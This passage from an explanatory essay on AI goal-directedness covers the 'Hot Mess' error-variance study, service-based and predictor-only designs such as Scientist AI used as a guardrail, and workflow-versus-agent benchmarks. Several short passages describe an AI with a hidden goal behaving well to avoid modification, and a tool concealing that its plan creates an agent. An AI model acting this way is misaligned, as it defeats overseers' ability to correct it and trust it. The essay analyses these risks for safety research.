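$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always outputs 12 has an average squared error of 4, all of it from bias. A model that outputs 8 half the time and 12 the other half has the same average squared error, but all of it comes from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. It is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

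The researchers usually ran each question at least 30 times on models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The questions covered science, general knowledge, software repairs and AI safety. In all four areas, errors became more erratic as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions need more reasoning, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but had more erratic errors.

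The pattern was less clear for larger models. In the Qwen3 family, their errors were more consistent on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

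Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is a poor guide to how dangerous a system is. For example, if a small model has a squared bias of 3 and a variance of 1, and a large one has 0.1 and 0.4, error-incoherence rises from 25% to 80%, even though the large model's total error is an eighth of the small one's and its answers vary less. RobertM also argues that in most of the experiments, errors became no more erratic, or even less so, as models grew. The research team agreed in a reply that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated the implications for AI safety.

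The finding about longer reasoning has another possible explanation. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that for many questions, a short argument can make only one or two answers look plausible, while a long argument can make almost any answer look plausible. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, regardless of the model. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that a single measure of erratic errors combines failures with different causes and remedies.

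Averaging several attempts reduced the variance, as expected, but an agent can't average its actions once it has deleted a file or sent a payment. Hägele and colleagues also chose tasks where the training goal and the intended goal were much the same. They warn that if developers reward the wrong thing, bias could dominate as models improve. Their results are therefore much stronger evidence about how models fail at tasks they are trying to do than about whether a model with a harmful goal would pursue it consistently.

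### Can anyone measure a goal objectively?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can objectively measure goal-directedness from a system's behaviour or internals. A test of behaviour has to assume which goal the system might have. A robot that keeps returning to its charger might be aiming for a full battery, a familiar location or the end of its shift, and any of these goals could explain the same movements. Examining a network's internals requires deciding what counts as a goal, because much of the information stored there influences what the network does, and most of it is not a goal. The paper recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting agents.

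Behaviour may also reveal less about a system's goals as systems improve. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a system with the wrong goal might behave well because this serves that goal, for instance by helping it avoid modification. Good test results would then be consistent with both the intended goal and a hidden one.

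The objection is strongest against a single score for how goal-directed a system is. Everitt and colleagues' score, for example, would change if they chose different tasks or abilities. But researchers can answer narrower questions without settling what a goal is. Bush and colleagues predicted that changing certain numbers would send the Sokoban player along a longer route, and it usually did. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes similar interventions to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those that store and maintain them. For a language model, researchers would have to find what looks like a stored goal, change it, and check whether the model's behaviour shifted towards the new goal across many unrelated tasks.

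## Can systems without goals of their own do the same work?

A company that wants a new medicine could give the whole project to one agent. Or it could ask one AI system for promising molecules, another to predict their side effects and a third to draft a trial, while its own staff decide what to do next. In the second arrangement, the goal belongs to the staff. Several proposals for advanced AI are similar attempts to get an agent's work from systems with no lasting aims, while the goal stays with people, in a written instruction or in code that people can read.

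### Dividing the work among services

Eric Drexler's 2019 report starts from how companies already build AI, as systems that do one job, such as translating a document, and then stop. Drexler thought this could continue even after AI surpassed people. Each system would get a bounded task, a budget and a deadline. If some systems could design, train and test new ones, the whole collection could learn any job, including improving AI, even though no single system had a long-term goal.

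Shah's *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* sketches how this might work for a long project. One service spends an hour producing a plan. Another spends an hour on the next step and leaves instructions for the service after it. Each may pursue its task single-mindedly, but only for an hour, so it gains nothing from acquiring money or computers that would only be useful next month.

That depends on how developers score the services. If they reward the planner for how the project turns out five years later, training favours planning five years ahead, even if each planning session is short.

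The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubted that services under human direction would stay competitive with agents, because work such as running a company is hard to split into hour-long tasks. An executive who loses a customer in March may apply the lesson in September, whereas a chain of services has to pass every such lesson along in its instructions. A commenter on Shah's post similarly objected that alternatives to agents have to be efficient as well as safe, and that competition may push their designs back towards agents. Shah replied that a system with some chance of causing a catastrophe is less efficient once that chance is counted. But buyers will count it only if they expect to suffer the harm themselves, and much of it would fall on other people.

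In 2023, Drexler developed the services idea into what he called an open agency, in which some AI models propose plans, others criticise the plans or predict their effects, people choose a plan, and further systems carry it out in bounded steps. Large organisations already make many decisions roughly this way. A flaw or hidden aim in one model should do less damage when other models check for faults.

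This protection depends on the critics making different mistakes. If three independent critics each miss a dangerous plan 10% of the time, all three will miss it 0.1% of the time. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, all three will miss it 10% of the time. The open agency also has people choose the plan, and buyers in a hurry will want to remove that step most.

### Borrowing the goal

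In 2024, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas drew on Drexler's work to propose a finer division of what an agent needs into four parts: goals, awareness of its situation, the capacity to plan, and the means to carry out a plan. A person usually has all four, but often gets some of them from someone else.

| Helper | What the helper supplies | What comes from the person helped |
|---|---|---|
| A coach | Planning | Goals, awareness and action |
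| A doctor who runs tests and prescribes home treatment | Awareness and planning | Goals and action |
| An employee who builds a website to a brief | Action, planning and awareness of local details | Goals and the wider picture |
| A doctor treating a patient in a coma | Awareness, planning and action | Goals |

An AI system could replace the helper in any row. In the last two rows it would be an agent, because it would choose and carry out actions, but it would work towards somebody else's goal.

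People can plan for goals they don't have. A homeowner can work out how a burglar would get in without wanting to steal anything. But it may be hard to train a powerful general planner without accidentally giving it goals of its own, and a dishonest developer could add some on purpose. Not every bias in the planner's advice would be dangerous, since a friend who never suggests breaking the law gives biased advice without seeking power.

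Separating the parts may also make them work less well. A good planner identifies missing information and finds it, as the plumber did by choosing each joint based on the last test. If a different system provides the awareness, the planner has to request each missing fact. Parts trained together will probably work together better than parts trained separately.

Shah's other options are still mostly agents, but their goals come from someone else. In one, a person gives an instruction in ordinary language and the AI interprets it with common sense. The AI would not resist a new instruction, even though it would stop the AI from finishing its current task, because the AI would understand that people want to be able to change their minds. Shah suggests that such a system could follow social norms, which are probably easier to learn than everything people value. Another option is an AI that plans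 only a day ahead. Shah thinks this might well be unsafe in a very powerful system, which could do a lot of damage in a day. He does not claim to know how to build either kind.

### An AI that only predicts

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, goes further and proposes Scientist AI, a system with no goals of its own. The user gives it a question and a possible answer, and it outputs the probability that the answer is true.

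A language model that learns to imitate people may not do this well, because what people write can differ from what is true. Suppose half of a restaurant's fish is fresh. The waiters always describe fresh fish as fresh, but they also describe stale fish as fresh nine times out of ten. A model that imitates the waiters will say "fresh" 95% of the time. Scientist AI should treat a waiter's statement as evidence and work out how likely it is to be true:

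$$P(\text{fresh} \mid \text{waiter says fresh}) = \frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.9} \approx 0.53$$

The waiter's word has barely changed the odds.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a predictor to reason like this by first rewriting its training text. Direct measurements, proofs and the results of computer programs would count as facts. Almost everything else would become a record of who claimed what and when. The predictor would have to estimate whether the claims were true as part of explaining why people made them. For harder questions, a second component would suggest intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, and the predictor would estimate how likely each one was to be true.

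Training must also ignore how the system's answers affect the world. If developers rewarded a system whenever its forecasts of bank failures came true, it might learn that forecasting a failure makes customers withdraw their money, which helps the forecast come true. Bengio and colleagues rule out such rewards. Training uses a fixed set of data, and developers may not choose between versions based on what happened after people used them. Later events can enter the data for a future version only as ordinary observations.

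A system like this could still guide action. Suppose a scientist has two equally likely theories and can run one of two experiments. The first would give a positive result 90% of the time under one theory and 10% under the other, while the second would do so 60% and 40% of the time. On average, the first experiment would provide 0.53 of the 1 bit of information needed to tell which theory is right, and the second would provide 0.03. The AI could predict the results under each theory and compare the experiments, and people could then run the more informative one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* uses this kind of procedure to argue that scientific research may not need agents.

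Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail by estimating how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm and blocking the action if the risk is too high. False alarms could make this expensive. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions a day, of which one is harmful, and the guardrail blocks 99% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. It would block about 100 harmless actions a day, and someone might have to review them before the work could continue.

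Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 paper that a user could also turn Scientist AI into an agent with something like Tallinn's "master" program, by repeatedly asking it what to do next and acting on the answers. They would put any agency the system needs into separate code and have the predictor check proposed actions for harm. The whole system could then be an agent, but people could read its goal in the code instead of looking for one inside a neural network.

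### How strong is the safety case?

The 2026 paper argues that the predictor itself is very unlikely to develop a hidden goal. Its main theorem has the form

$$P(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R$$

The paper takes all the predictors that training might start from and groups them by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* is the most that training could multiply that share.

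Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. Suppose a harmful plan could succeed only if 40 separate safety checks all failed, and each had a 50% chance of failing. The chance of all 40 failing would be about one in a trillion. Even if training made this a thousand times more likely, the chance would be only about one in a billion.

This example assumes that the checks fail independently, but errors often share a cause. KataGo repeatedly misjudged rings of stones because of the same weakness in its network. A predictor with a serious misconception about a type of virus might similarly underestimate the danger in every question about that type. Bengio and colleagues argue that *C* is small because training never rewards harm, but that doesn't rule out accidental patterns of error like these. Only experiments can show whether the predictor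 meets the theorem's conditions for safety.

Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to build the system. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the safety case does not cover misuse, honest mistakes or larger agentic systems built on the predictor, though LawZero is working on such systems. The method is also unfinished, since the paper specifies what the rewritten training text must be like but does not give an algorithm for producing it.

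Learning from a fixed set of data may also be a handicap. The passive Atari networks could predict the results of a player's usual moves but not of unusual ones. A guardrail will often have to judge actions that hardly anyone has tried. Scientist AI's designers want it to recognise when it is uncertain and decline to answer. That is cautious, but an agent will get little done if its guardrail often declines to answer.

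LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In July 2026, Nvidia donated computing resources for training and evaluating the system's core components (LawZero, 2026). Two months later, Canada and Germany jointly committed up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026). This is a lot for a non-profit, but a small fraction of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the same quarter.

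LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. They will check the actions of other AI systems, such as Claude and Gemini, so Scientist AI will start by supervising agents rather than replacing them.

### How much agency do buyers want?

These designs would have a better chance if buyers didn't want very strong agents. Grace (2022) argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that buyers may not want them. Grace imagines a range of systems that keep a room at 68°F. A thermostat is at one end. A better system might also open and close the windows. The system at the far end takes every worthwhile opportunity to control the temperature, including rebuilding the house, paying for research and founding a mining empire.

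Grace uses the term "weak pseudo-agents" for systems well short of that extreme. They make an outcome much more likely without looking for every possible way to bring it about. For example, an enormous set of rules such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north" might tidy a house reliably. Nothing in the rules would make the system search for strange new ways to tidy, or change itself to pursue tidiness more consistently.

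Buyers want some goal-directedness because it saves them from working out how to achieve an objective. But if they can't specify exactly what they want, a system that pursues its instructions too thoroughly will cause side effects they dislike. Grace therefore expects the most profitable level of agency to be somewhere in the middle. Similarly, employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways.

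Buyers could choose more agency than is best for society if some of the damage falls on other people. Suppose the level of agency, *a*, ranges from 0 for a pure tool to 1 for a system that takes every effective route to its goal. A system with agency *a* brings the buyer a benefit of 100*a* and causes expected damage of 80*a*². A buyer who bears all the damage will choose an *a* of about 0.63. If a quarter of the damage falls on other people, the buyer will choose about 0.83. Grace likewise expects buyers to choose more agency than is best for society, but sees no reason to think they would choose a very high degree.

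Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein replied that the important question is how hard the objective is. They call a system goal-directed if it achieves some objective fairly reliably, however it works internally, and they think buyers clearly want that. They agree that a weak pseudo-agent could drive a car from one place to another. But nobody has ever prevented all diseases, so a system that could do so reliably would need new methods, many of which might involve acquiring resources or manipulating people.

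Competition can also make objectives harder to achieve. An AI that places advertisements very well might win an election, but if the other party gets one too, each side needs a system that can beat an opponent with a powerful AI. Jenner and Treutlein accept that people won't knowingly deploy systems that lead to disaster, but point out that people might not notice the harm at first, or that methods for controlling AI might work up to some level of ability and then suddenly fail.

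The reply is convincing about what very hard objectives require, but a new way to achieve one isn't necessarily dangerous. By writing text and running code, OpenAI's agents found a proof that had eluded mathematicians for decades. Curing diseases or winning elections involves other people and their property, so a thorough search for methods is more likely to turn up harmful ones. Grace's argument fits well with most of the jobs companies pay for, such as handling complaints or arranging deliveries, because people already know methods that work.

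### Would a tool recommend an agent?

A tool that only gives advice might recommend building an agent. In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong imagines a user asking a tool for the best plan to achieve some goal with the resources the user controls. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be more capable than anything else the user has. Armstrong argues that the best plan for almost any goal would then be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal.

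This need not be explicit in the plan. The plan might lead someone to copy the tool's software into an agent, or it might have people consult the tool constantly and always do what it recommends.

A commenter on Armstrong's post objected that a tool does nothing by default. Someone who tells it to make a million paperclips and stop, the commenter argued, would not expect it to create an agent that keeps making them, because that would disobey the instruction to stop. Armstrong answered that a tool can suggest a plan and then stop, as instructed, even if the plan is to build an agent. The commenter was not persuaded, and replied that Google Maps doesn't send people to Timbuktu when they ask the way to Tunbridge Wells.

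In Karnofsky's formula, the disagreement is about *A*, the set of actions the tool compares. A route-finder's *A* contains only routes, so it can't recommend an agent however clever it is. A general adviser has a much larger *A*, so if asked how to answer 10,000 customer emails a day, it could sensibly recommend buying an agent, because agents are good at that. It could give this advice without wanting anything, though the title of Armstrong's post suggests otherwise.

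Armstrong's argument is therefore another form of the economic one. If creating an agent is the cheapest way to get something done, a good adviser will say so. The user can still refuse, or exclude such plans from the search. The greater danger is that the user won't recognise that a complicated plan will create an agent. Armstrong also suggests that the tool might conceal this, but to do so it would need preferences about what happens after it answers.

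### Workflows and agents on the same tasks

Developers can already compare the two approaches by putting the same language model in a workflow, where people have fixed the steps, and in an agent. Anthropic's guide *Building Effective Agents* (2024) advised developers to use the simplest design that worked. It recommended workflows for well-defined tasks, because workflows are more predictable, and agents for open-ended problems where the number of steps can't be known in advance. Agents usually cost more and take longer, and their mistakes can compound.

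That year, a workflow called Agentless did better than existing open-source agents on a set of 300 real bugs in open-source software. It always followed the same sequence of finding the relevant code, writing several possible fixes, then testing them and choosing one. It fixed 96 of the bugs, or 32%, at an average cost of 70 cents per bug.

By the end of 2024, the two approaches performed about equally on a set of 500 problems from the same source. Agentless solved 50.8% using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Anthropic gave the same model a command line and a file editor and let it choose its own steps, it solved 49%. The gap is nine problems, which could be due to chance.

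Agents then improved quickly. In 2025, a program of about 100 lines, which did little more than let a model run commands until it had finished, solved 65% of those 500 problems. By the end of the year, the best models solved about 74% using the same program. But these models were newer, and they might have improved a workflow's results too.

There is reason to expect better models to help agents more than they help workflows. Suppose a workflow takes three steps and could handle 60% of bugs, while an agent takes 20 steps and could handle 95%. Each attempt succeeds only if every step is right.

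| Chance that each step is right | Workflow's success rate | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 51% | 34% |
| 99% | 58% | 78% |
| 99.9% | 60% | 93% |

With the weaker model, the agent makes too many mistakes to benefit from its flexibility. As the model improves, the workflow soon reaches the limit of what its designers planned for, while the agent keeps getting better. Real agents can also notice and correct some of their mistakes, which would let them overtake the workflow sooner.

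Companies were still cautious with agents at the end of 2025. *Measuring Agents in Production*, a study that included a survey of 306 people who build or run agents, found that 68% of the agents in use took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Developers' biggest problem was reliability. Tests by Epoch AI in November 2026 suggest that caution still makes sense for much office work, since none of the six models met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

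Better models seem to have strengthened the case for using agents rather than workflows, most clearly in programming, where an agent can run its code to see whether it works. The evidence is weaker for work that can't be checked this way. A cleaner test would run a 2026 model on the same varied jobs, both in a good workflow and as an agent, and compare the cost of each acceptable result, including the time people spent checking.

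The workflow can be cheaper to use even when the agent succeeds more often. In the example with 99% reliability, the agent takes 20 steps on every bug and the workflow takes three. If a company can tell from tests which fixes have failed, it can try the workflow first and send the 42% of bugs that remain unfixed to the agent. That takes an average of about 11 steps per bug, compared with 20 for the agent alone.
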